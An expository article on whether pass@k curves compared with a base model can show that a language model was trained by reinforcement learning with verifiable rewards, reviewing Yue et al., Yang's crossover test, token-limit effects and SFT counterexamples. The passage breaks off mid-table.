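# Can pass@k curves against the base model still reveal reinforcement learning after pass@k-objective training?

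## What is a pass@k curve, and why would it reveal reinforcement learning?

A pass@k curve plots the share of problems that a language model solves at least once in k independent attempts, with k running from one into the hundreds or thousands. The measure suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Because a model samples its answers at random, it may fail a problem nine times and solve it on the tenth. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares these curves for models trained by reinforcement learning and the checkpoints they started from. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the starting checkpoints solved more with hundreds, so the curves crossed. The one distilled model in the comparison, which had learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions, stayed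 above its starting checkpoint at every k. This contrast suggests that an outsider could test for reinforcement learning just by sampling answers from a model and its starting checkpoint and checking whether their curves cross.

### Two ways to train a model further

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and so a probability π(y | x) to every response y to a prompt x. Developers first train the model on a large amount of text and then train it further for particular tasks. The base model is the exact checkpoint (saved state of the network) from which the further training under examination started. It may already have been fine-tuned.

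Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate solutions by making them more probable. The developer supplies the problems and their solutions. *Select and Improve* (2026) defines the training objective as maximising the sum of log π(y | x) over all pairs of problem x and solution y in the data. The solutions may come from people or from another model, and training on a stronger model's solutions is called distillation.

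Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs problems and a checker, but no solutions. The model writes its own responses, a program gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and training raises the expected reward. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which replaced the learned reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback with a verification function. The *Tulu 3* objective also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, measured by KL divergence, but many later training runs drop this penalty.

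*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the RLVR algorithm mentioned most often. For each problem, the current model generates a set of G responses, called a rollout group (G was 64 in the original work), and a checker or reward model scores them. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if two of eight responses are correct, and correct responses score 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a response is assigned that response's advantage, and the update makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable. Clipping limits how much any one update can gain from changing a token's probability. The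 older algorithm PPO needs a second network to estimate a response's expected reward. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which saves considerable memory and computation.

### Defining and estimating pass@k

Let p be the probability that a single sample solves a given problem. All k independent samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model's pass@k on a benchmark is the average of this quantity over the problems. At k = 1, it is ordinary accuracy. For any problem with p above zero, however small, the quantity approaches 1 as k grows, so a pass@k figure means little unless k is stated.

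Coverage is the set, or the share, of problems that a model solves at least once within a stated number of samples. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single attempt can miss many of the problems a model would solve with more samples. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, one model solved 15.9% with one sample and 56% with 250. Measured as a share, coverage equals average pass@k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) refers to an average success rate instead, because "coverage" suggests that a model either can or cannot solve each problem, when its probability of success varies from problem to problem.

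Nobody observes p directly. One could draw k samples per problem and look for a success, but the result is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew n samples instead, with n at least as large as k, counted the c correct ones, and used

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the proportion of k-sized subsets that contain only failures, so the estimator is the chance that a random subset of the samples already drawn includes a success. It is unbiased. The tempting shortcut, putting c/n into the formula in place of p, is not: it comes out too low on average, because 1 − (1 − p)^k bends downward in p. With one success in 256 samples and k = 128, the unbiased estimate is exactly 0.5 and the shortcut gives 0.39.

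When k equals n, the estimator is 1 for any problem with at least one correct sample and 0 for the rest. At that point the curve shows the fraction of problems solved at least once, so one lucky sample can change a problem's score from 0 to 1.

The sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks tokens other than the most probable ones, also affects the pass@k curve. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one 679-million-parameter model was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since a more varied set of attempts is more likely to contain a success. Anyone comparing two models has to fix the temperature and report it.

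### How two curves come to cross

The difference curve D(k) is the trained model's pass@k minus its base model's on the same problems. A crossover is a change of sign in D(k), with the trained model leading at small k and trailing at larger k. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, writes D(k) as the average of (1 − P)^k − (1 − Q)^k, where P and Q are the base and trained models' success probabilities on a randomly drawn problem.

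Two problems are enough to produce a crossover. Suppose the base model solves an easy problem with probability 0.3 and a hard one with probability 0.02. Training raises the first probability to 0.9 and lowers the second to 0.0001.

| | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, easy problem | 0.300 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Base model, hard problem | 0.020 | 0.276 | 0.994 |
| **Base model, average** | 0.160 | 0.636 | 0.997 |
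| Trained model, easy problem | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Trained model, hard problem | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.025 |
| **Trained model, average** | 0.450 | 0.501 | 0.513 |
| **D(k)** | +0.29 | −0.14 | −0.48 |

With one attempt, the trained model's gain on the easy problem raises its average score by 0.3, while its loss on the hard problem lowers it by only 0.01. With more attempts, the base model soon becomes almost certain to solve the easy problem too, and the trained model's advantage there disappears. The base model is still ahead on the hard problem, which the trained model would need about 6,900 attempts to have an even chance of solving. The trained model still leads at six attempts, by 0.500 to 0.498, but the base model leads at seven, by 0.525 to 0.500.

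The trained model can still solve the hard problem, but it does so two hundred times less often than before training. At any number of samples the examiner can draw, that success rate looks much the same as zero.

### Where the claim comes from

Researchers had reported crossings of this kind before 2025. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that *DeepSeekMath* had reported a similar pattern for one instruction-tuned model on two benchmarks, and that another group had seen pass@k decline in a small model. Yue and colleagues documented the crossing more broadly, which made it central evidence in the debate over what RLVR does. Their paper was a best-paper runner-up at NeurIPS.

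For mathematics, they took the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B, and paired each with a public RLVR version from the SimpleRLZoo project, which had applied GRPO directly to these base models and rewarded only correct answers. The benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American competition. They added two models known for strong AIME results, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. For programming, they used two models, one of which, DeepCoder-14B, was built on a checkpoint distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For problems with images, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry questions. They gave both models in each pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled at a temperature of 0.6, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per response in the main runs. They drew 128 samples per problem on most of the mathematics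 sets and 1,024 on the AIME and AMC competition problems.

In these comparisons, the RLVR models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128. On AIME, Oat-Zero and DAPO started nearly 30% above their base models but fell below them as k grew. The base models also overtook the RLVR models on programming and visual problems.

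On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RLVR version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On part of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems. The RLVR model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved, but missed four that it had.

A base model with a thousand tries at a numerical answer could guess it, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind the rare successes, on problems with accuracy above zero but below 5%. Of 25 such GSM8K problems that the base model had answered, 24 had at least one response with sound reasoning. On AIME the count was five out of six, after they set aside one unclear case. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where a guess is unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests. Yue and colleagues also raised the RLVR model's temperature until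 its output was as random as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so the gap is not simply an effect of sampling both models at the same nominal temperature.

The paper's controlled runs are less tidy than its headline. Here Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition-level problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, with six different RLVR algorithms, and measured up to k = 256. On 821 held-out problems from the same collection, three of the six (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) were still level with the base model or slightly ahead at k = 256, by margins of one to five problems. On MATH500, a separate benchmark, all six still led. The GRPO run, which they continued for longer, shows what more training did (all figures in per cent):

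| | Training problems, pass@1 / pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 / pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

With only MATH500 and 256 samples per problem, an examiner would have seen no crossover after 150 training steps but would have seen one after 450, with a gap of 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500. Whether a model's curve crosses the base model's evidently depends on the length of training, the problems, and the number of samples per problem. Differences this small also need a statistical test, and when Yang applied one to public RLVR models, including four from this study, few of the visible crossings passed.

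The evidence on imitation is much thinner because it comes from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Its curve was well above the base model's at every k, while the curve of Oat-Zero, an RLVR model trained from the same base, was not. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation adds reasoning patterns the base model lacked, while RLVR uses patterns it already had. To support this, they report that the base model assigned relatively high probability per token to the RLVR model's responses, similar to what it assigned to its own more typical responses, but they checked this on only two AIME problems.

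The conclusion may well be right, but the distilled model differs from Oat-Zero in both its training method and the source of its training solutions, which was a far stronger teacher. The comparison lacks a model that would separate these two effects, such as an SFT model trained on solutions no better than its base model's own. The distilled model's lead at large k could therefore come entirely from the teacher rather than from imitation itself.

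### The detection problem

An examiner has a checkpoint and the base model it came from, and must decide whether the further training was RLVR or SFT on given solutions. The examiner can sample from both models, up to some budget, on problems with an automatic checker, but cannot see the training data, logs or intermediate checkpoints.

The crossover test classifies a model as RLVR-trained if D(k) is positive at small k and negative at some larger k within the budget. It is wrong if an imitation-trained model crosses or an RLVR model does not. The result applies only to the training between the two checkpoints being compared. For example, DeepCoder-14B is an RLVR model relative to its distilled starting point, but relative to the original Qwen model it is the product of imitation followed by reinforcement learning. In that second comparison, asking which of the two methods produced the model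 has no correct answer.

Likelihood can be a more direct sign of SFT than a pair of pass@k curves, but it is much less useful for detecting RLVR. SFT directly raises the probability of the sequences in its data, so unusually high likelihood on those sequences is evidence of it. RLVR optimises reward, and detectors that rely on likelihood largely stop working. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) points out this difference in the related task of finding out whether particular problems were in a model's training data. An examiner who lacks the training solutions cannot run the likelihood test for SFT either, and has to work from what the two models produce.

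With a reward of 1 or 0, the expected reward on a problem is the probability p of solving it in one attempt, so ordinary RLVR maximises average pass@1. It does not directly optimise pass@256. In the two-problem example, a developer who cares about pass@1 would prefer the trained model, which scores 0.450 compared with the base model's 0.160.

In pass@k-objective training with k = 16, the developer rewards the success of a set of 16 samples instead of each sample separately. By that measure, the same trained model scores 0.501 and the base model scores 0.636, so training that turned the base model into this one would have lowered its own objective. A competent optimiser would avoid that result and most likely improve the model on the hard problem, since the base model already solves the easy one almost every time in 16 attempts. The crossover test relies entirely on the drop at larger k, and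 this training works directly against that drop. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a developer may simply want a model that does well with many attempts.

We can't tell from the definition alone whether the crossover goes away. Training optimises pass@k on the training problems and at the k chosen for training, which can't exceed the number of responses sampled per problem in each update. Yue and colleagues sampled 8 responses per problem, and 32 in one run. An evaluator can draw a thousand samples per problem, on problems that weren't used in training.

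## How reliably does a crossover show that a model was trained by reinforcement learning?

A crossover is a weaker sign of reinforcement learning than the published plots suggest. Some RLVR models fall behind their base models at large k, but others stay level or ahead up to the largest k tested. Imitation training can also raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Many crossovers in published plots are too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the evidence comes from Yang, who developed a statistical test for crossovers, ran it on public RLVR models, and trained models from the same base model with GRPO and SFT to compare them.

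### Testing the whole curve at once

Papers that report uncertainty for pass@k usually put a separate error bar at each k, which covers only the estimate at that k. A crossover involves two values of k, and readers find them by looking along the whole curve. Across 128 values of k, chance will put the trained model clearly behind somewhere more often than a 95% error bar implies.

The standard remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. It is too strict here because the estimates at k = 64 and k = 65 come from the same samples and are almost identical, so testing 128 values of k creates far fewer than 128 separate chances of a false alarm. In simulations matched to one public model, Bonferroni gave a false alarm 1.5% of the time when the target was 5%. It detected a real loss in 11% of runs, compared with 22% for Yang's test.

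That test works on the difference curve D(k) and treats each problem as one observation:

1. For each problem i and each k, compute the unbiased pass@k estimate for both models and subtract the base model's from the trained model's. Call the result ψᵢ(k). Subtracting problem by problem removes the variation in difficulty that the two models share.
2. Average ψᵢ(k) over the m problems to get the estimated difference curve D̂(k). The spread of ψᵢ(k) across problems, s(k), gives the standard error s(k)/√m.
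3. Simulate the noise. Draw one random multiplier gᵢ per problem from a standard normal distribution and compute Z(k) = (1/√m) Σ gᵢ (ψᵢ(k) − D̂(k)), with the same gᵢ at every k.
4. Repeat this 4,000 times and record the largest value of |Z(k)|/s(k) along each simulated curve. Let c be the value that 95% of these maxima stay below.
5. Draw the band D̂(k) ± c·s(k)/√m. With enough problems, it contains the entire true curve about 95% of the time.

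Each problem keeps the same multiplier at every k, so a problem that pulls a simulated curve down at k = 64 also pulls it down at k = 65, as it would if someone repeated the experiment with new problems. Separate multipliers for each k would remove this correlation and make the band too wide. In Yang's most detailed example, c is about 2.55, compared with 1.96 for an error bar at a single k.

Yang certifies a crossover only if the whole band is above zero at some k and below zero at some larger k. The trained model can't fall behind during the initial stretch where the band is above zero, and it must have fallen behind by the first k where the band is below zero.

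A weaker, one-sided version of the test uses the lowest point of each simulated curve to compute a p-value for the hypothesis that the trained model isn't behind its base at any k. A small p-value indicates that the trained model is behind at some k, but it doesn't establish a crossover, because a model that was behind at every k would also produce a small p-value.

### Few of the visible crossings pass

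Yang applied the test to nine public RLVR checkpoints with limits of 3k to 16k tokens per response, which are typical of published evaluations. Half of the 1,000 problems came from MATH500 and half from the training data of DeepScaleR, one of the nine models. DeepScaleR and ProRL both start from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Five checkpoints come from SimpleRL-Zoo, including four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence.

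| Model | Token limit | Curves visibly cross at k = | p-value for a loss | Crossover certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 16k | 27 | .029 | no |
| ProRL-1.5B | 16k | 56 | .20 | no |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-7B | 8k | 25 | .017 | narrowly, before correction |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-14B | 8k | 34 | .15 | no |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-32B | 8k | 34 | .050 | no |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Llama-3.1-8B | 8k | 74 | .41 | no |
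| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8k | none | >.99 | no |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | 8k | none | >.99 | no |
| LUFFY-1.5B | 3k | none | >.99 | no |

Six of the nine pairs of curves visibly cross, but only one crossing meets the criterion. Even there, the top of the band drops below zero only from k = 114, and by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Testing several models also makes a false positive more likely. Yang corrects for this with Holm's method, which requires the smallest p-value in a group of tests to be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests. For the group of four SimpleRL-Zoo models from Yue and colleagues, this threshold is 0.0125, and the 7-billion-parameter model's p-value of 0.017 is above it. None of the nine pairs shows a statistically significant crossover after the correction.

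### Why more problems help more than more samples

An uncertified crossing may still be real. For example, at 16k tokens and 256 samples per problem, ProRL's base model solved 22 problems that ProRL never solved, and ProRL solved 13 that the base model never solved, for a net loss of nine problems out of 1,000. If each of these 35 problems was equally likely to go either way, the net count would typically vary by about six (the square root of 35), so a loss of nine is not unusual.

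More samples would measure each of the 1,000 problems more precisely, but the examiner would still have only 1,000 problems to represent all the others. Yang separates the two sources of error:

Var D̂(k) = (1/m) × (variance of the true difference across problems + average sampling noise within a problem).

The number of problems divides both terms in the brackets, while drawing more samples per problem reduces only the second. For a crossover like DeepScaleR's at 16k, an examiner who draws about a million responses has a 97% chance of detecting the loss with 4,000 problems and 128 samples per problem from each model, but a 75% chance with 1,000 problems and 512 samples. For ProRL at 16k, the design Yang used (1,000 problems, 256 samples) would detect a loss of the estimated size only 21% of the time. Reaching 80% would take 8,000 problems.

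The AIME comparison by Yue and colleagues looks statistically weak because the models differed on only four problems, all in the base model's favour. If each were equally likely to favour either model, all four would favour the base model by chance one time in sixteen.

### How the token limit changes the verdict

A response that reaches the token limit before giving an answer counts as wrong. Base models often write longer responses than their RLVR versions, or fail to stop, so a tight limit usually costs them more. Yang ran DeepScaleR and its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three limits:

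| Token limit | Cut-off responses, base / DeepScaleR | D(1) | D at the largest k | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | 30.6% / 12.2% | +.191 | +.005 (k = 64) | no crossing |
| 16k | 15.5% / 1.9% | +.083 | −.011 (k = 256) | visible crossing at k = 27, not certified |
| 32k | 5.6% / 0.4% | +.076 | −.015 (k = 64) | certified crossover, first loss between k = 9 and 33 |

With the same two models, an examiner would have found no reason to suspect RLVR at the 8k limit but a certified crossover at 32k. DeepScaleR's lead with one attempt also shrinks from 19.1 points at 8k to 7.6 as the limit rises, so more than half of its apparent gain at 8k came from the base model running out of tokens. The 16k result is also unstable, because on 500 fresh problems DeepScaleR stayed ahead up to k = 64, the largest k tested there.

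The bias can also go the other way. On 542 programming problems with an 8k-token limit, DeepScaleR and ProRL both improved on their base model's pass@1 and showed no certified crossing. With a 2k limit, half of the base model's responses and 61% to 82% of the RLVR models' ran out of tokens, and both RLVR models scored below the base model at every k up to 64.

Raising the token limit does not always help a model finish its responses. The plain Qwen2.5-1.5B model left 78% of its responses unfinished at 8k tokens and 77% at 32k. Its two RLVR versions stay far ahead at every k, and much of that lead probably comes from having learned to finish a response. A pass@k comparison should therefore include how many responses each model failed to finish, as Yang recommends.

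### Two crossovers in four at 32k tokens

For a cleaner test, Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems, removed any that appeared in DeepScaleR's training data, and fixed the analysis plan before sampling. Every model had a 32k-token limit and 128 samples per problem. Yang also tested two more RLVR models, AceReason and Skywork-OR1, which both start from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

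| Model | D(1) | D(128) | Curves visibly cross at k = | p-value for a loss | First loss between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +.076 | −.020 | 22 | .0027 | k = 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +.114 | −.021 | 25 | .0022 | k = 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-7B | +.053 | +.008 | none | >.99 | no certified loss |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +.037 | −.001 | 15 | .66 | no certified loss |

Both smaller models have certified crossovers that hold after correction for the four tests. The losses are small, about two percentage points, and come from locked problems, which the base model solved at least once and the trained model never solved.

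Truncation still affected the base model more here (7.8% of its responses, compared with 0.7% of DeepScaleR's). Yang therefore calculated the effect of counting some of the base model's failed, cut-off responses as correct. This would deepen DeepScaleR's loss at large k and reduce its lead at small k. The crossover remained certified until more than 83% of those responses were counted as correct. But on the 342 problems where neither model ran out of tokens, the estimated loss was only 0.3 points and the test could not certify it, partly because there were so few problems.

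AceReason stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 128, and Skywork-OR1 was level with its base model at k = 128. Skywork-OR1 ran out of tokens more often than its base model, which should have made a crossover easier to find. Either model might still cross at some k above 128. The result may not be due to the models' size, because they also differ from the 1.5-billion-parameter models in training data and recipe. Both models were trained with RLVR, but the crossover test missed both at a budget of about 136,000 responses per model.

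### GRPO and SFT from the same base model

Public models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the training method. Yang therefore trained five models from one checkpoint, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using a pool of 8,000 problems. Four used GRPO for 100 updates. Three of these used rollout groups of 4, 8 and 16 responses per problem, respectively. The fourth used groups of 4 and a penalty one-tenth as strong for moving away from the base model. The fifth model used SFT for three epochs (passes through the data) on the 1,405 problems in the pool that came with solutions.

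The evaluation used 3,000 new problems and ran to k = 4,096. Yang drew 256 samples per problem from every model, then drew 4,096 fresh samples per model on the 700 hardest problems, where at least one model had succeeded eight times or fewer. On the other 2,300 problems, every model is almost certain to succeed within a few hundred attempts, so they cancel out of D(k) at larger k. The last column of this table converts the differences at k = 4,096 into numbers of problems:

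| Training | First k at which the model trails | p-value for a loss | Lead at k = 4,096, in problems out of 3,000 (95% band) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 214 | .043 | −10 (−29 to +9) |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 178 | .008 | −17 (−37 to +3) |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 234 | .045 | −16 (−36 to +4) |
| GRPO, groups of 4, weak penalty | 216 | .075 | −14 (−33 to +5) |
| SFT | never | 1.00 | +24 (+7 to +41) |

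All four GRPO models fall behind the base model near k = 200 and are still behind at k = 4,096, while the SFT model stays ahead, with its whole band above zero at every k. Only the GRPO model with groups of 8 has a certified crossover, with its first loss between k = 95 and 791. At k = 4,096, the bands of all four GRPO models include zero. The agreement among the four is encouraging, but they are not independent confirmations because they share a base model, training problems and test problems.

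This is the best available evidence that the training method matters, and it supports the crossover test, but it leaves several other explanations open. The SFT model may have changed less, since SFT raised pass@1 by 12 percentage points and GRPO with groups of 8 raised it by 23. In the longer run by Yue and colleagues, pass@k at large k fell further as GRPO continued, and SFT might show a similar decline if it continued until its pass@1 gain matched GRPO's. The SFT model also learned from fewer problems.

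It is also unclear where the SFT solutions came from. Yang calls them reference solutions when describing the training but refers to rejection-sampled SFT when discussing the results, which would mean that a model generated the solutions and a checker kept the correct ones. Solutions from a better source could by themselves explain a lead at large k, as they could for the distilled model that Yue and colleagues tested. Yang also tested only one SFT model, so we can't tell how much the result would vary with the learning rate, the number of epochs or the data.

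The 3,072-token limit may have favored all five trained models over the base model. In the LUFFY comparison, the same base model ran out of tokens on 12.8% of its responses at a similar limit. If the limit hurt the base model about as much here, it would make GRPO's deficit against the base model look smaller than it is and SFT's lead look larger.

The test also requires a lot of sampling, about 3.6 million responses per model over two rounds. An examiner who stopped at 256 samples on Yang's earlier set of 1,000 problems would have found no certified crossover in any of the GRPO models, and the estimated chance of detecting a loss there was at most 7%.

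Extrapolating from a smaller sample doesn't work either. Yang fitted a statistical model to the first 256 samples per problem and used it to predict D(4096). The central prediction was positive for GRPO with groups of 4 and negative for SFT. Both signs were wrong, although the uncertainty ranges contained the measured values. The extrapolation fails because 256 samples can't distinguish a success probability of 0.001 from one of 0.00001, since both will most likely produce no successes. With 4,096 samples, the chance of at least one success is 98% for the first and 4% for the second.

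### When imitation also lowers pass@k

Training by imitation can also raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to answer 12,000 MATH problems directly, without reasoning, and tested it on 500 others.

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After epoch 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
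| After epoch 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| After epoch 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| After epoch 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Suppose an examiner treats the checkpoint after epoch 1 as the base model and the one after epoch 4 as the trained model. All the training between the two is imitation, yet D(1) is +3.0 points and D(4K) is −19.5. The loss at 4K is nearly ten times the losses Yang certified in DeepScaleR and ProRL, and far too large to be chance on 500 problems. The crossover test would wrongly classify the training as RLVR.

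The explanation is that the two training objectives are closely related. When a solution consists only of the final answer, its probability π(y | x) is also the probability of solving the problem in one attempt. SFT then raises the logarithm of the same quantity that RLVR raises directly, and neither objective rewards a model for keeping some probability on a second answer. Chen, Raventós and colleagues found that the model put increasing probability on its most likely answer during training, and that by the end only a small portion of its highly confident answers were correct. On the problems where it is confidently wrong, further attempts mostly repeat the same mistake. The easiest training problems contributed most to this. Near the end of the first epoch, further training on them was already worsening results with many attempts.

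This example is a limited guide to reasoning models because a short answer leaves far less room for variety than a solution of several thousand tokens. The table also compares epochs only with one another, so it doesn't show whether the final model would fall below the original Llama-3-8B.

The problem extends to models that write out their reasoning. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) report in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* that during SFT of reasoning models, pass@1 reliably improves while pass@k "rapidly deteriorates". They averaged the weights of the latest SFT checkpoint with those of an early one, which recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and also improved pass@1. Longer SFT could therefore create a crossover, and routine checkpoint averaging could remove it.

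The variant of SFT also matters. *PriFT* (2026) examines DFT, which weights each token in the training data by the probability that the current model gives it. This reinforces outputs that are already likely. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DFT did well at small k but levelled off sooner than other fine-tuning methods as k rose to 64, and it left a large share of tokens with almost no randomness.

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, found a crossover against the actual base model. A small system for string-transformation puzzles improved over three rounds of self-training, without a stronger model to learn from. The trained model scored higher at its normal number of attempts, but the base model overtook it at large k, in four training runs across two sets of tasks.

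Self-training is hard to classify as either RLVR or imitation. In its common form, a model generates solutions, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model learns to imitate the rest. With a reward of 1 or 0, the gradient of expected reward on a problem equals the success probability p times the average gradient of log π(y | x) over the model's correct solutions. SFT on those same solutions follows that average gradient without the factor p. At the start of training, the two methods therefore push the model in the same direction on each problem and differ only in how they weight the problems. A crossover after self-training is a false positive if the examiner counts self-training as SFT, but a correct detection if the examiner is testing whether the model learned from its own checked attempts.

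SFT on a stronger model's solutions is the easiest case for the crossover test, because the new solutions can raise coverage even as training narrows the model's output. The test is least trustworthy when SFT runs for many epochs or uses solutions no better than the base model's own. Nobody has run Yang's test on a large and varied set of SFT models, so its false-positive rate is unknown.

### Lucky guesses at large k

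A model with enough attempts can also find a right answer without solving the problem. Random guessing on a four-option question succeeds within ten attempts 94% of the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would hit a given answer within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, but a base model whose wrong answers are more varied has more chances to hit the right one. Guessing can therefore raise the base model's curve at large k and help produce a crossover.

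Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, responded to the crossover results with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its RLVR version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, on five mathematics benchmarks, and used an 8-billion-parameter language model to check each chain of thought several times. They report separate results for requiring at least one, a majority, or all of the checks to approve. They also read many cases themselves and found that the base model frequently reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. They argue that ordinary pass@k gives the base model too much credit and hides an improvement in reasoning from RLVR.

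The objection is reasonable, but CoT-Pass@K has a similar weakness at large k, because a single mistaken approval counts a problem as solved. Suppose a base model reaches the right answer by bad reasoning in 10% of its samples, and the checker wrongly approves 2% of those. Each sample then has a 0.2% chance of being a false success, and the chance of at least one in 1,024 samples is 87%. Requiring every check to approve would reduce this error but also reject more sound solutions.

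Some evidence suggests that guessing doesn't fully explain the crossovers. Yue and colleagues found sound reasoning for most of the roughly thirty rarely solved problems they checked. Yang's 32k test and the controlled comparison included no multiple-choice problems, which are the easiest to guess. Results conflict on programming problems, where guessing rarely works. Yue and colleagues saw the curves cross, while Yang certified no crossover at 8k tokens, but with only 542 problems.

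Whether the base model's rare correct answers come from sound reasoning or from guesses matters a great deal for understanding what a model learns from RLVR. It matters less for detection, which only needs a statistic that differs between RLVR and SFT. But a crossover that depends on guesses will change with the format of the answers. It could also appear after SFT, which narrowed the range of answers in Yang's comparison too, though less than GRPO did.

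### How far a crossing should change the odds

The strength of a crossover as evidence of RLVR depends on how often crossovers appear after each kind of training. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50% of RLVR models and 5% of SFT models have a certified crossover under a fixed protocol, and that an examiner initially considers the two kinds of training equally likely. A crossover is then ten times as probable under RLVR, so finding one raises the odds of RLVR to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. Finding none lowers the probability to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.95), or about 34%. The absence of a crossover is much weaker evidence than its presence because half of the RLVR models have none.

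Both rates are assumptions. The 50% happens to match the two certified crossovers among four public models at 32k tokens, but a sample of four is compatible with almost any rate. The 5% could be far too low for SFT that runs over many epochs. If 25% of SFT models crossed, a crossing would raise the probability of RLVR from 50% to only 67%. With the original rates and a prior probability of 10%, a crossing would raise it to about 53%. If pass@k-objective training cut the crossing rate among RLVR models to 5%, the same as for SFT, a crossing would not change the probability.

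## Why does ordinary reinforcement learning make the curves cross?

In the simplest model of RLVR, rewarding correct answers never makes a problem harder to solve, so the curves never cross. Real training differs in two relevant ways. It learns about each problem from a small group of samples, and it uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update that helps with one can hurt another. In the two models with certified crossovers at 32k tokens, Yang traced the loss to only about 3% of the test problems, where the trained model had settled on wrong answers.

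### With exact training, no problem gets harder

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, sorts a model's possible responses to a problem into two modes, correct and incorrect, with total probabilities p and 1 − p. Suppose training finds the exact optimum of expected reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. That optimum multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, e^β, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one. A weaker penalty means a larger β. The new success probability is

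p′ = p·e^β / (p·e^β + 1 − p).

In other words, training multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by e^β. This factor is greater than 1, so every problem with p between 0 and 1 gets easier. In the earlier two-problem example, training raised the easy problem from 0.3 to 0.9 and lowered the hard one from 0.02 to 0.0001. Multiplying the odds by 21 would also raise the easy problem to 0.9, but it would raise the hard one to 0.3, so the trained model would lead at every k.

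The pass@k curves of intermediate checkpoints would not cross the base model's either. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that if a model has separate parameters for each problem and is trained with exact gradients, p rises at a rate proportional to the variance of the reward. Variance can't be negative, so p never falls on any problem. Liu concludes that the curves can cross only if something is shared between problems, but notes that small rollout groups can make p dip temporarily.

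### Groups with no correct response

An RLVR run can't measure p exactly, because it has only the G responses in each rollout group to go on. By the same reasoning as for pass@k, all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. With the common group size of 8:

| Success probability p | Group of 8 contains no success | At least one success in 256 attempts |
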